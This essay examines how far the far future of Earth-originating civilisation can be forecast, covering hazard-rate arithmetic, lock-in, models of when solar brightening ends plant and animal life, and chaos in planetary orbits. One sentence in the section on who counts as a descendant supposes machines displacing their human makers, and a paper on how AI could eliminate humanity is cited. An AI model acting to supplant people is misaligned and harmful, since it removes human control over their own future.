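# The next several hundred million years of Earth-originating civilisation, and how far they can be predicted

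## The question, the timescales and the arithmetic of survival

Earth-originating civilisation means any technological society descended from today's human one, whether its members are humans, altered humans, some later species or machines. Its fate over the next several hundred million years depends partly on physics and partly on choices that nobody has made yet. The Sun's slow brightening follows from well-understood physics, whereas political forecasts tend to go wrong within decades. The question therefore divides into three smaller ones: which features of the far future anyone can forecast, how far ahead, and on what evidence.

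A hundred million years (100 Myr) is nearly 20,000 times as long as people have been writing. The earliest writing, on clay tablets from the Mesopotamian city of Uruk, dates from about 3100 BC, according to Getty's *Where Did Writing Come From?* A span of 100 Myr is also more than 300 times the age of *Homo sapiens*, which the philosopher Toby Ord puts at about 300,000 years in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Geology offers a closer comparison. The dinosaurs died out 66.04 Myr ago, according to the argon dating described in Physics Today's *A sharpened meteor impact dinosaur wipeout connection*, and 100 Myr is about one and a half times as long.

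### Who counts as a descendant

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) aims to turn this subject into a field of study. It defines "human civilization" broadly, as any civilisation that traces back to the present human population. Given long enough, genetic drift alone will probably turn humans into a different species, and people may also build new beings, biological or robotic, that can carry a civilisation on. Under a narrower definition, researchers would have to keep asking whether the inhabitants of the far future were still human. Other papers use similar wording. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which concerns the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis,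 2026) simulates the collapse and recovery of "Earth-originating civilization".

A probability of survival means very little unless its author says what is surviving and for how long, because the answer changes with the definition. If people slowly evolved into what a biologist today would call a new species, the civilisation would outlast *Homo sapiens*. If a war destroyed all industry but scattered farmers lived through it, the species would continue without a technological society, at least for a while. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction, on the ground that people live in many places and do not all depend equally on modern infrastructure. If machines displaced their makers and went on building things, the broad definition would count the machines' society as a continuation of the civilisation, however terrible the change was for the people who lost out.

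### Four kinds of trajectory

A trajectory is the whole course that a civilisation takes over the time it could exist. Baum and colleagues plot it as a graph of population, output or some other measure against time. They warn that today's measures may stop making sense. For example, it is unclear how to count the population of a society of software. Ord instead plots the value of humanity at each moment, so that the area under the curve represents the worth of the entire future. Ord's graph suits an ethical argument, but the simpler one is enough for forecasting.

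Baum and colleagues sort possible futures into four types, and a single future can belong to more than one. On a *status quo* trajectory, neither the state of civilisation nor its underlying trends change radically. The United Nations' population projections for 2100, which range from roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion people, all fit this type.

A *catastrophe* trajectory includes at least one event that seriously harms civilisation. Extinction is the simplest case to analyse. If some people survive, their descendants might rebuild, live for a very long time without farming or industry, or die out later. Baum and colleagues expect that survivors would probably recover agriculture. They are much less sure about industry, which arose independently only once, in Britain, perhaps because of cheap coal that later generations would find harder to obtain. They stress that their analysis is tentative,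 but judge that lost industry is about as likely to return as not.

*Technological transformation* puts civilisation on a fundamentally different course. The candidates the paper discusses are manufacturing with atomic precision, the re-engineering of human biology, and artificial intelligence that surpasses people in important respects. Finally, an *astronomical* trajectory carries civilisation beyond Earth. This requires self-sufficient colonies, because settlements that depend on supplies from Earth would end when Earth's civilisation did.

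Their main finding is that the status quo probably will not last. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, which sets an outer limit. They argue that something is likely to end or transform civilisation long before then, because major extinction events recur in the geological record and technology is changing fast. Agriculture and industry have each remade society already. They also consider the possibility that civilisation is tougher than it looks and radical technology never arrives, but they suspect that people living in a status quo are at least as likely to overrate its durability as to underrate it.

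The importance of this finding depends on the meaning of "status quo", which can be defined very narrowly or very broadly. Baum and colleagues concede that one could dispute whether today's civilisation continues the status quo of 1,000 years ago, or even of 20 or 30 years ago. Under a strict definition, the status quo ends within a lifetime and the finding is close to trivial. If the term only means large populations with cities and farms, all on Earth, the status quo might last a very long time, and the argument then has to rely on the extinction record and the Sun.

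### Five positions on what comes instead

If the present state of things passes, something else follows, and people disagree sharply about what. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list five possible claims in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which between them cover the main positions:

- Near-certain extinction: humanity will almost certainly die out within the next million years.
- Darwinian spread: competition will carry intelligent life out among the stars and push it rapidly towards maximal reproductive fitness.
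- Moral convergence: as intelligent beings reflect on ethics, they will reliably come to pursue some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- Permanent unpredictability: what intelligent life will choose is deeply uncertain, and there will never be a date at which anyone could predict its choices over the following 1,000 years.
- Contingent stability: it is possible to hold many features of society steady for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes, so the long run depends on what happens early on.

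People who expect extinction, Darwinian spread or moral convergence think the outcome is basically settled today. Those who believe in permanent unpredictability think it never will be. The three authors appeal to advanced AI to defend contingent stability, the claim that the future is open now but could become fixed fairly soon.

### Hazard rates

Some of these disagreements turn on a single quantity. The hazard rate is the probability per year that something ends or changes, given that it has lasted until then. If the rate keeps a constant value r, the probability of surviving for t years is

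e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply this formula to the human species, and it works equally well for a civilisation, an institution or a radioactive atom.

Even a small annual hazard makes survival unlikely if it persists for long enough. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per year, a person who lived for 80 years would have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing the end of civilisation. The chance of civilisation surviving 1 Myr at that rate is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44). For at least an even chance of lasting 100 Myr, rt (the average annual rate multiplied by the number of years) must be no more than 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The average rate must therefore be no more than about 7 in a billion per year.

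| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | 1 Myr | 100 Myr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | e^(−100) | e^(−10,000) |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 37% | e^(−100) |
| 7 in a billion | 99.99% | 99.3% | 50% |

The human record is too short to show whether the yearly risk of extinction has ever been as low as 7 in a billion, the rate needed for an even chance of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude from the roughly 2 Myr history of the genus *Homo* that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is likely below 1 in 870,000. That upper limit is about 165 times the needed rate. The true natural rate could be far lower, but the estimate excludes human-made dangers.

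If the rate varies, r becomes the average rate over the period, so the chance of survival depends only on the total hazard, added up year by year. An even chance of survival allows a total of 0.69, regardless of when the hazard occurs. A civilisation could face a century of risk at 1 in 200 per year, which adds 0.5 to the total, and still have an even chance of reaching 100 Myr if the rate afterwards averages no more than about 2 in a billion per year.

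*Survival Strategies* (2008) considers survival over unlimited time. If the yearly chance of survival is constant and below 1, the chance of lasting n years goes to zero as n grows, but it stays above zero if the hazard falls fast enough. If the hazard drops each year to 60 per cent of what it was the year before, the chance of surviving for ever equals the chance of surviving two and a half years at the starting rate. Redundancy is one way to make a hazard fall. If several hard drives hold the same data, the data are lost only in a year when every drive fails, so adding more drives each year keeps lowering the risk. This works only if the drives fail independently, which is not the case when a single disaster can destroy every copy.

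Not knowing the rate also changes the arithmetic greatly. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) considers a rate that is constant but unknown, with every value between zero and some maximum K equally likely. The chance of surviving to time t, averaged over those possible rates, then shrinks roughly as 1/(Kt), which is far slower than an exponential. If K is 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of lasting 1 Myr is about 1 per cent, compared with e^(−100) when the rate is known to be exactly 1 in 10,000. Most of that 1 per cent comes from the slim possibility that the true rate is under 1 in a million per year. Ord notes that the result holds only if the possible rates run all the way down to zero. If the rate certainly exceeds some fixed minimum, the decline eventually becomes exponential.

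To be 99 per cent sure that humanity will be gone within 1 Myr, a person who claims to know the extinction hazard must put its average at nearly 5 in a million per year or higher. That rate isn't outlandish, but it needs some justification beyond the length of the period.

### When a forecast stops being informative

A civilisation's form of government, values and size can all change while it survives. The usual difficulty in predicting these features is that today's facts stop being useful. A forecast is informative if it does better than the base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. Researchers who study natural systems use much the same test. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) treats a variable as predictable for as long as the forecast differs from the long-run distribution. *Quantifying the Predictability of ENSO Complexity* (2022), which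 deals with the El Niño climate cycle, measures this difference using relative entropy, which is zero when the two are identical.

A toy example shows the decay. Suppose a society can take two forms, A and B, such as a single world government and a patchwork of states. Each year, A changes to B with probability a, and B changes to A with probability b. Let both probabilities be 1 in 1,000. The chance of finding the society in form A after t years is higher by e^(−(a+b)t) if it is in A today than if it is in B.

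| Years from now | Chance of A, starting in A | Chance of A, starting in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 9% | 82 points |
| 1,000 | 57% | 43% | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 50.0000001% | 49.9999999% | about 2 in a billion |

Beyond 10,000 years, which is a ten-thousandth of 100 Myr, a forecaster who knows everything about civilisation's present form would give the same odds as one who knows nothing about it.

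The long-run share of time spent in each form is still predictable. For form A it is b/(a+b), here one half. Over 100 Myr this society would switch about 100,000 times, and the share of time it spent in form A would almost certainly be within half a percentage point of 50 per cent. If the rate of switching from B to A were three times the rate from A to B, the share would be 75 per cent, and one could forecast a 75 per cent chance of A for any remote date. Blanco and colleagues calculate a similar share, the fraction of its lifespan for which a civilisation is technologically active. Across their ten imagined futures, each 1,000 years long, it ranges from about 0.38 to 1.00. Using such a share to forecast over 100 Myr means assuming that the rates behind it will hold, or at least average out, for all that time.

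For the influence of the present to wash out, the switching rates must also stay above zero. If the toy society has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of its current form becoming permanent, a society that starts in A ends up frozen in A with a probability of about 50.25 per cent, against 49.75 per cent for one that starts in B. This gap of half a percentage point never shrinks, and it is more than two million times the difference that remained after 10,000 years of free switching. If the yearly chance of freezing is 1 in 1,000, the probabilities become two in three and one in three. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that a society with some fixed chance every year of entering a stable state should eventually end up in one. Extinction is clearly such a state, because the rate of return from it is zero. Believers in permanent unpredictability and believers in contingent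 stability disagree about whether a living civilisation could ever enter one.

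## Climate models of when Earth stops supporting complex life

The Sun will keep getting brighter whatever form Earth-originating civilisation takes. The threat this poses stays close to zero for hundreds of millions of years and then climbs to certainty, so forecasters need to estimate a date rather than a constant hazard rate. Astronomers agree closely about the brightening but are much less sure when it will end plant and animal life. Estimates since 1982 range from 100 Myr to nearly 1.9 billion years (1.9 Gyr) from now. All of them exclude deliberate intervention, though a sufficiently capable civilisation might shade the Earth or move it further from the Sun.

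### Why the Sun brightens

The Sun shines by fusing hydrogen into helium. Each helium nucleus replaces four hydrogen nuclei, which leaves fewer particles in the core to hold up the layers above. The core contracts, becomes denser and hotter, and fusion speeds up. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, use a simple formula for the result:

S/S₀ = 1 / (1 − 0.38 t/4.55)

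Here S is the sunlight reaching Earth t billion years from now, S₀ is today's amount, and 4.55 is roughly the Sun's present age in billions of years. For t = 1, S/S₀ = 1/(1 − 0.38/4.55) = 1.091, so the Sun will be about 9 per cent brighter than today. The increase is only 0.8 per cent over the next 100 Myr, but reaches about 4 per cent after 0.5 Gyr and about 20 per cent after 2 Gyr.

The formula above implies that the Sun was about 28 per cent dimmer when the Earth formed than it is today, in line with the usual estimate of 20 to 30 per cent. Forecasts of the brightening have barely changed in sixty years. *Causes and timing of future biosphere extinctions* (Franck, Bounama and von Bloh, 2006) cites a 1967 prediction by the astrophysicist Unsöld that the Sun would be about 40 per cent brighter in 3.5 Gyr, and the formula gives 41 per cent for the same date.

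### The carbon dioxide thermostat

Predicting the Earth's temperature requires more than predicting sunlight, because the temperature also depends on carbon dioxide, which traps heat. Over long periods, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air depends in turn on the temperature.

The carbonate-silicate cycle links them. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide. Some of it dissolves in rain, which reacts with silicate rocks to produce calcium and bicarbonate ions, and rivers wash these into the sea. Marine organisms use them to build shells, which sink and form carbonate rock. The Earth's moving plates drag that rock into the mantle, where heat and pressure turn it back into silicate rock and release the carbon dioxide, which volcanoes emit again.

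Rocks weather faster in a warmer climate, so when a brighter Sun warms the surface, weathering removes more carbon dioxide from the air. This weakens the greenhouse effect and partly offsets the warming. Haqq-Misra and Wolf put the cycle's response time at about 0.5 Myr, which is fast compared with the Sun's brightening, though far too slow to help with this century's emissions.

Land plants could die out in two ways. If the thermostat works well, the planet stays mild but runs out of the carbon dioxide that plants need for photosynthesis. If it works badly, there is enough carbon dioxide but the planet gets too hot for them.

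Which of these happens first depends mainly on how strongly weathering responds to temperature. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, use a standard equation for the global weathering rate W:

W/W₀ = e^((T − T₀)/Tₑ) × (p/p₀)^β

T is the average surface temperature, p is the amount of carbon dioxide in the soil, and the zeros mark reference values. Tₑ is the amount of warming that multiplies weathering by e, or about 2.7, so a small Tₑ means a strong response to temperature. The exponent β measures the response to carbon dioxide. In the long run weathering must remove as much carbon dioxide as volcanoes supply. If volcanic output stays constant, W/W₀ must stay at 1, and the equation becomes

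p/p₀ = e^(−(T − T₀)/(βTₑ))

Most older studies set Tₑ at about 14 °C and β at 0.25. With those values, soil carbon dioxide must fall by about 77 per cent for the planet to settle at a temperature 5 °C higher. Graham and colleagues prefer Tₑ = 31 °C and β = 0.41, from a fit to evidence about past climates. With their values, the same warming requires a fall of only 33 per cent.

Only the product of β and Tₑ matters in this calculation. In Graham and colleagues' model, plants starve if the product is below 7.3 °C and overheat if it is above. The older values give 3.4 °C, so plants starve, and the newer ones give 12.7 °C, so they overheat. Most of the recent research puts Tₑ between 30 and 40 °C, which favours overheating. However, a 2022 study of weathered clays estimated Tₑ at about 12 °C, and Graham and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out starvation.

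### What plants can stand

Land plants capture carbon in three main ways. The most common is C3 photosynthesis, which almost all trees use and which accounts for roughly 70 to 82 per cent of plant growth on land. C4 plants, such as maize, sugar cane and many grasses, concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme that captures it, so they can live with much less of it in the air. Cacti, agaves and some orchids use crassulacean acid metabolism (CAM). They take in carbon dioxide at night, store it as an acid, and use it during the day with their pores closed to save water.

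Before industrialisation the air held about 280 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. Early studies assumed that C3 plants die below 150 ppm, but Graham and colleagues give a range of about 30 to 100 ppm, depending on the species and the temperature. The traditional limit for C4 plants is 10 ppm, which Graham and colleagues lower to 2.9 ppm.

The 2.9 ppm figure applies to C4 plants. Graham and colleagues calculated it from a model of photosynthesis, as the concentration at which a C4 leaf takes in as much carbon dioxide as it gives off. They add that it may be too high, since several real plants can survive on less. Haqq-Misra and Wolf attribute the figure to C3 plants in their introduction and to C4 plants later in the same paper.

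The carbon dioxide limit for CAM plants is closer to a guess. Haqq-Misra and Wolf tentatively set it at 1 ppm and use the same figure for water plants, many of which can take up dissolved bicarbonate instead of relying on carbon dioxide from the air. Graham and colleagues left CAM plants out, partly because they knew of no simple model of how these plants respond to heat and carbon dioxide.

Estimates of how much heat land plants can survive have also risen. Most earlier studies assumed that land plants die out when the average surface temperature reaches 50 °C. Yet *Tidestromia oblongifolia*, a plant that thrives in Death Valley summers, photosynthesises fastest at 47 °C and is still close to its peak at 50 °C. Graham and colleagues raise the limit to 65 °C, based on *Dichanthelium lanuginosum*, a grass from geothermal soils. The grass can stay healthy for weeks with its roots at 65 °C for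 ten hours a day, if it hosts a particular fungus that carries a particular virus. Those conditions are much less demanding than living permanently on a planet with an average temperature of 65 °C, though mountains and the poles would be cooler than the average and some plants might survive there.

### How the estimates have changed

In *Life span of the biosphere* (1982), Lovelock and Whitfield pointed out that carbon dioxide was already close to its lower limit, so it could not fall much further to offset the brightening Sun. Their very simple climate model treated the whole planet as a single point. In it, carbon dioxide fell in about 100 Myr to 150 ppm, the level at which C3 photosynthesis ends, which they took to be the end of the biosphere.

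Ten years later, Caldeira and Kasting (1992), in *The life span of the biosphere revisited*, allowed for C4 plants. Their model also treated the planet as a single point, but they fitted its greenhouse effect to 143 runs of a more detailed model of a column of air. They included the effect of living things on weathering. In the model, C4 plants survived for another 0.9 Gyr if carbon dioxide was the limit, and 1.5 Gyr if heat was.

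Several later estimates were shorter. Franck's group accounted for the slow cooling of the Earth's interior. As the interior cools, the plates slow down and volcanoes emit less carbon dioxide, while growing continents expose more rock to the rain. Both changes lower the carbon dioxide in the air, so plants run out of it sooner. Graham and colleagues report that the group's 2000 paper put the end at about 500 Myr, although Franck's own later summary gives 600 Myr.

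*Biotic feedback extends the life span of the biosphere* (Lenton and von Bloh, 2001) assumes that plants speed up weathering much more than earlier models had allowed. In its model, this delays the loss of carbon dioxide, and complex life lasts at least 0.8 Gyr and perhaps 1.2 Gyr before it overheats. *The end of life on Earth is not the end of the world* (Mello and Friaça, 2019) combines models of the mantle, the atmosphere and plant life. It estimates that C4 plants will die out in 0.84 Gyr, with a range of 0.74 to 1.11 Gyr.

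Graham and colleagues then nearly doubled the usual estimate of about 1 Gyr. They modelled C3 and C4 plants separately and found an effect that delays carbon dioxide starvation. Plant roots release carbon dioxide into the soil, which speeds up weathering. As plants become less productive, they release less, so weathering slows and more carbon dioxide stays in the air. With the newer weathering values, the decline in carbon dioxide stops about 1.1 Gyr from now and temporarily reverses. The plants eventually overheat, after about 1.6 Gyr if their limit is 50 °C and as late as 1.86 Gyr if it is 65 °C. Across the full range of plausible weathering values, however, the estimates go as low as 0.55 Gyr.

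Their model included only weathering on land. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) added the reaction between carbon dioxide and rock on the ocean floor. If this seafloor weathering responds strongly to temperature, plants die out nearly 300 Myr earlier, from lack of carbon dioxide instead of heat. If the response is weak, including it hardly changes the result. The evidence does not yet show which is right.

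Zhu and colleagues also let volcanic output vary at random, keeping the strong seafloor response and running the model 10,000 times at each level of variability. Plants died out within 0.8 Gyr in fewer than 1 per cent of runs with low variability, but in 84 per cent when variability was ten times as great. An intermediate level best matches reconstructions of the past billion years, and at that level Zhu and colleagues say only that the chance of plants dying out within 1 Gyr is below 50 per cent. Some of the early extinctions may be artefacts of the model, which often shuts volcanoes down almost completely at high variability.

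Haqq-Misra and Wolf were the first in this series to use a three-dimensional climate model, which represents winds, clouds and ice across the globe. They ran it 29 times with different amounts of sunlight and carbon dioxide, and used the results to outline two extreme futures. In one, weathering does not respond to the warming and carbon dioxide stays at 400 ppm. In the other, weathering responds so strongly that the average temperature stays constant.

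| Gyr from now | Average temperature if carbon dioxide stays at 400 ppm | Carbon dioxide needed to stay at about 15 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 °C | 400 ppm |
| 0.5 | 23 °C | 135 ppm |
| 1.0 | 28 °C | 34 ppm |
| 1.5 | 36 °C | 6 ppm |
| 2.0 | 75 °C | 0.45 ppm |

If carbon dioxide stays constant, the planet reaches 50 °C after 1.68 Gyr and 65 °C after 1.87 Gyr. If temperature stays constant, carbon dioxide falls to 10 ppm after 1.35 Gyr, 2.9 ppm after 1.64 Gyr and 1 ppm after 1.84 Gyr.

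The longest estimate is now almost 19 times the one from 1982, and none of the increase comes from a revised understanding of the Sun. Much of the recent increase comes from a lower ppm limit and newer weathering values, as Graham and colleagues' model shows. With the 1992 weathering values and the old 10 ppm limit, the model gives a lifespan of about 0.9 Gyr, the same as Caldeira and Kasting's. Lowering the limit to 2.9 ppm raises this to 1.3 Gyr, and switching to the newer weathering values (with the 65 °C limit) raises it to 1.8 Gyr. The physics of the Sun therefore supports a forecast billions of years ahead, but the date when Earth stops supporting complex life still depends on measurements of rocks and leaves.

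### Why the models' agreement is weak evidence

The estimates from 1992 to 2021 mostly cluster around 1 Gyr, but Haqq-Misra and Wolf show that the models behind them are not independent, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Lenton and von Bloh, Franck's group (in 2000) and Graham and colleagues all built on Caldeira and Kasting's climate model. Others relied on a 1997 model by Williams and Kasting. Both models derive from work that Kasting and others published in 1993, so an error in the original treatment of heat and sunlight could affect all of these estimates.

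There are signs of such an error. When Haqq-Misra and Wolf held carbon dioxide constant and increased the sunlight, the simple models generally warmed more than the three-dimensional ones. Their own model's radiation code has a separate origin, so its results are an independent check on the older results.

The three-dimensional result still comes from only one model. The "29 climate models" mentioned in Live Science's *Study suggests life on Earth has around 1.8 billion years left* were 29 runs of that model. Its longest lifespan, 1.87 Gyr, is close to Graham and colleagues' 1.86 Gyr partly by coincidence, because both use the 65 °C limit but assume different histories of carbon dioxide. The fairest comparison is with Graham and colleagues' case in which carbon dioxide stays fairly close to today's level. In that case, the plants overheat after 1.66 Gyr, about 200 Myr earlier than in the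 three-dimensional model.

### When the oceans go

Extreme heat would eventually remove the Earth's water as well. At present, a cold layer high in the atmosphere freezes most water vapour out of rising air. In a *moist greenhouse*, at average temperatures around 60 to 77 °C, much more vapour gets past this layer. Sunlight then splits the water molecules, and the hydrogen escapes to space. A *runaway greenhouse* is faster. Water vapour traps heat, which evaporates more water, but such a humid atmosphere can radiate only a limited amount of heat to space. Once the absorbed sunlight exceeds that limit, the oceans evaporate completely.

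In Caldeira and Kasting's model, the moist greenhouse begins in about 1.5 Gyr and the Earth loses all its surface water by about 2.5 Gyr. Three-dimensional models have not narrowed the range. In 2013 Leconte and colleagues found that a runaway greenhouse could begin in 1.1 Gyr. In 2015 Wolf and Toon, using an earlier version of Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, found that one would not begin for about 2.2 Gyr, although water loss would make the Earth uninhabitable slightly sooner.

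The disagreement is largely about clouds. With about 10 per cent more sunlight than today and similar amounts of carbon dioxide, the average temperature is about 62 °C in Leconte and colleagues' model and 34 °C in a 2018 version of the rival model. Results also differ between versions of the rival model. In the 2015 version, the temperature jumped to about 59 °C when sunlight rose by 12.5 per cent, which should happen about 1.3 Gyr from now according to the solar formula. In the 2026 version, it reaches only 36 °C with 14 per cent more sunlight. Haqq-Misra and Wolf list several code changes that could explain differences between versions, but they did not test them one by one. If the hotter results are right, plants could overheat several hundred million years earlier than Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimate.

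### Could animals run out of oxygen first?

Oxygen loss could end animal life while some plants were still alive. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, estimate that oxygen will stay above 1 per cent of its present level for another 1.08 ± 0.14 Gyr. People would be in danger well before oxygen fell even to 10 per cent of its present level. But the collapse is quick on a geological timescale, with oxygen falling below 10 per cent after an average of 1.05 Gyr.

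Photosynthesis replenishes oxygen, while volcanic gases, rocks and decay use it up. In Ozaki and Reinhard's model, rising heat and falling carbon dioxide weaken photosynthesis until it can no longer replace the oxygen being lost. They ran nearly 400,000 simulations starting 600 million years ago, each with different values for the poorly known quantities. They kept the 4,787 that roughly reproduced today's air, temperature and seawater chemistry, and ran those into the future. When they held the Sun's brightness constant, the long-term decline in oxygen disappeared. In about 4 per cent of the runs, oxygen stayed above 1 per cent of today's level throughout the simulated period.

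The estimates of 1.08 and 1.86 Gyr rest on different assumptions about weathering, so the gap between them does not show that plants will outlast animals by almost 0.8 Gyr. Ozaki and Reinhard assume that weathering responds fairly strongly to temperature, with Tₑ between 8 and 22 °C. Graham and colleagues get their longest lifespans by rejecting that assumption. According to Graham and colleagues, land plants in Ozaki and Reinhard's model starve after 1.0 to 1.3 Gyr, at about the same time as the oxygen disappears. If weathering responds weakly, carbon dioxide would last longer and might support oxygen production for longer, but the planet would also be hotter. The survival of land plants would not be enough to maintain the oxygen. When Ozaki and Reinhard repeated their simulations without any land plants, they got almost the same date, 1.04 Gyr.

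Heat might also kill off animals before plants. In 2006, Franck and colleagues assumed that complex life could not survive an average temperature above 30 °C, and estimated that it would last another 0.8 Gyr. A more generous limit of 45 °C extended this to 1.2 Gyr. Mammals could face dangerous heat much earlier if the continents merge into one.

### What the models leave out

Haqq-Misra and Wolf fixed the sunlight and carbon dioxide for each run and let the climate settle, rather than simulating the full 2 Gyr. The dates come from interpolating between runs. For example, 1.68 and 1.87 Gyr come from a straight line between the temperatures at 1.5 and 2.0 Gyr. If the real climate jumped suddenly in that interval, as the simulated climate did in the 2015 version of the model, both dates would change.

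These steady-state runs also have no working carbon cycle, ocean currents or moving continents. They therefore cannot simulate a drop in volcanic activity that lasts tens of millions of years and then reverses, even though one such episode could kill plants that would have done well under average conditions. The two extreme futures are also not strict limits on the earliest and latest possible dates. A rise in volcanic activity could push carbon dioxide above 400 ppm and bring overheating forward. Zhu and colleagues mention a more drastic possibility, in which weathering slows as the planet warms. This feedback would amplify disturbances, and carbon dioxide could reach uninhabitable levels within a few million years.

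Evolution is the hardest thing to allow for. Land plants have existed for only about 0.5 Gyr, and these forecasts cover a period two to four times as long. C4 photosynthesis probably appeared between 24 and 35 Myr ago, perhaps in response to falling carbon dioxide, and has since evolved independently in at least 62 lineages. Nothing about the plants alive 40 Myr ago would have suggested that a land plant could live on 10 ppm of carbon dioxide. At least one living species already combines C4 and CAM photosynthesis. The models hold plants' tolerances fixed because no theory predicts which new ones will evolve, or when. The astrobiologist Andrew Rushby, who worked on one of the earlier estimates, made the same point to Live Science and called the new results "broad estimates".

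Evolution could shorten the time complex life has left as well as extend it, because plants change the climate. By breaking up and acidifying soil, they seem to make silicate rocks weather between two and ten times as fast, which lowers carbon dioxide. A future group of plants that sped up weathering even more could cause other life to starve sooner.

### The next several hundred million years

In every estimate since 1992, at least some land plants survive for another 500 Myr or so. C3 plants could die out much sooner. Mello and Friaça expect carbon dioxide to fall below the C3 limit in 170 Myr, with a range from 60 to 490 Myr. In Graham and colleagues' model, C3 plants last 0.5 Gyr with the older weathering values and 0.8 Gyr with the newer ones. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's constant-temperature scenario, carbon dioxide drops below 150 ppm after about 450 Myr but takes about 1 Gyr to reach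 30 ppm, the level at which the hardiest C3 plants would fail.

Unless trees evolve a way around the problem, the Earth could therefore lose its forests within several hundred million years. But with the newer weathering values, Graham and colleagues find that C4 plants become more productive than they are today and do not fall below today's level until about 1.1 Gyr from now. A civilisation that still depended on farming could grow C4 crops such as maize and sugar cane long after wheat had failed.

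## Orbits, continents and natural catastrophes

Astronomers can forecast the Sun's brightness billions of years ahead, but they cannot predict which side of the Sun the Earth will be on 100 Myr from a given date. Although both forecasts rely on well-tested physics, small errors in the solar forecast stay small, whereas those in the planets' positions grow until the forecast is worthless.

### Chaos in the planets' orbits

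A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time, L, is the time over which such a difference grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. After a time t, an error that started at size d has grown to

d × e^(t/L)

and it keeps growing until it is as large as the system allows.

The planets pull on one another, which makes their orbits chaotic. Jacques Laskar reported this in 1989 in *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System*. Computers were then too slow to follow every planet around the Sun for millions of years, so Laskar averaged out the orbital motion and kept only the slow changes in the shape and tilt of the orbits. The simplified equations still had 153,824 terms, but a computer could solve them in 500-year steps and cover 200 Myr in a few hours. Laskar found a Lyapunov time of about 5 Myr for the inner planets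 (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars).

Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, gives an example of how quickly errors in predicting the Earth's position can grow. If astronomers have the position wrong by 15 metres, and the error grows tenfold every 10 Myr, it reaches 150 metres after 10 Myr and 1,500 km after 50 Myr. After 100 Myr it is 150 million km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

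These figures are rounded. With a Lyapunov time of exactly 5 Myr, the error would grow 7.4-fold every 10 Myr and reach 150 million km after 115 Myr. Knowing the Earth's position a million times more precisely, to within 15 thousandths of a millimetre, would extend the forecast by only 60 Myr. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) gives a similar limit, with an error of 1 cm growing to the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 90 to 150 Myr.

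The Earth's orbit can be predicted much further ahead than the Earth's position along it. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* reports 1,600 simulations of the next 5 Gyr, and the Earth's orbit did not become unstable in any of them. Changes in the orbit's shape should alter the average sunlight reaching the Earth by only about 0.2 per cent over the next billion years, so orbital chaos hardly affects forecasts of when the planet will overheat.

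### Could the planets collide?

Beyond about 100 Myr, a single simulation shows only one of many possible futures. Astronomers therefore run many simulations from slightly different starting points and count the outcomes. In 2009 Laskar and Gastineau ran 2,501 of them, each covering 5 Gyr and consistent with what astronomers know about the planets today. In about 1 per cent, Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated, and in many of those cases Mercury then hit Venus or the Sun. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) reports 16 collisions among the 2,501 runs (0.6 per cent) and 42 in 10,560 runs of a simplified model (0.4 per cent).

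In one of the 2009 runs, the orbits of the inner planets became unstable after about 3.4 Gyr. Laskar and Gastineau then ran 201 variations on that case. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, and Venus did in 18. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* questions whether such disasters are real, because the earlier calculation may not have followed Mercury's closest approaches to the Sun finely enough.

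The low risk depends on a small effect of general relativity. The orbits of Mercury and Jupiter both swivel slowly around the Sun. If they swivelled at the same rate, Jupiter's repeated tugs would stretch Mercury's orbit. General relativity makes Mercury's orbit swivel about 8 per cent faster, which keeps the two rates further apart. Without this effect, the chance of a collision within 5 Gyr would be about 60 per cent, according to Laskar.

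All these simulations leave out other stars. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, estimate that about 19 stars per Myr come within 3.3 light-years of the Sun. Almost all pass too far away to matter. The solar system lost at least one planet within 5 Gyr in five of 1,000 simulations that included passing stars, compared with one in 1,000 without them.

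Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, so Kaib and Raymond ran another 2,000 simulations. Each included a stellar encounter so strong that there is a 5 per cent chance of one in the next 5 Gyr. About 11.3 per cent of these simulations lost a planet. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 0.56 per cent chance that a passing star will destabilise the planets, on top of the 0.8 to 1 per cent chance that they will become unstable without one.

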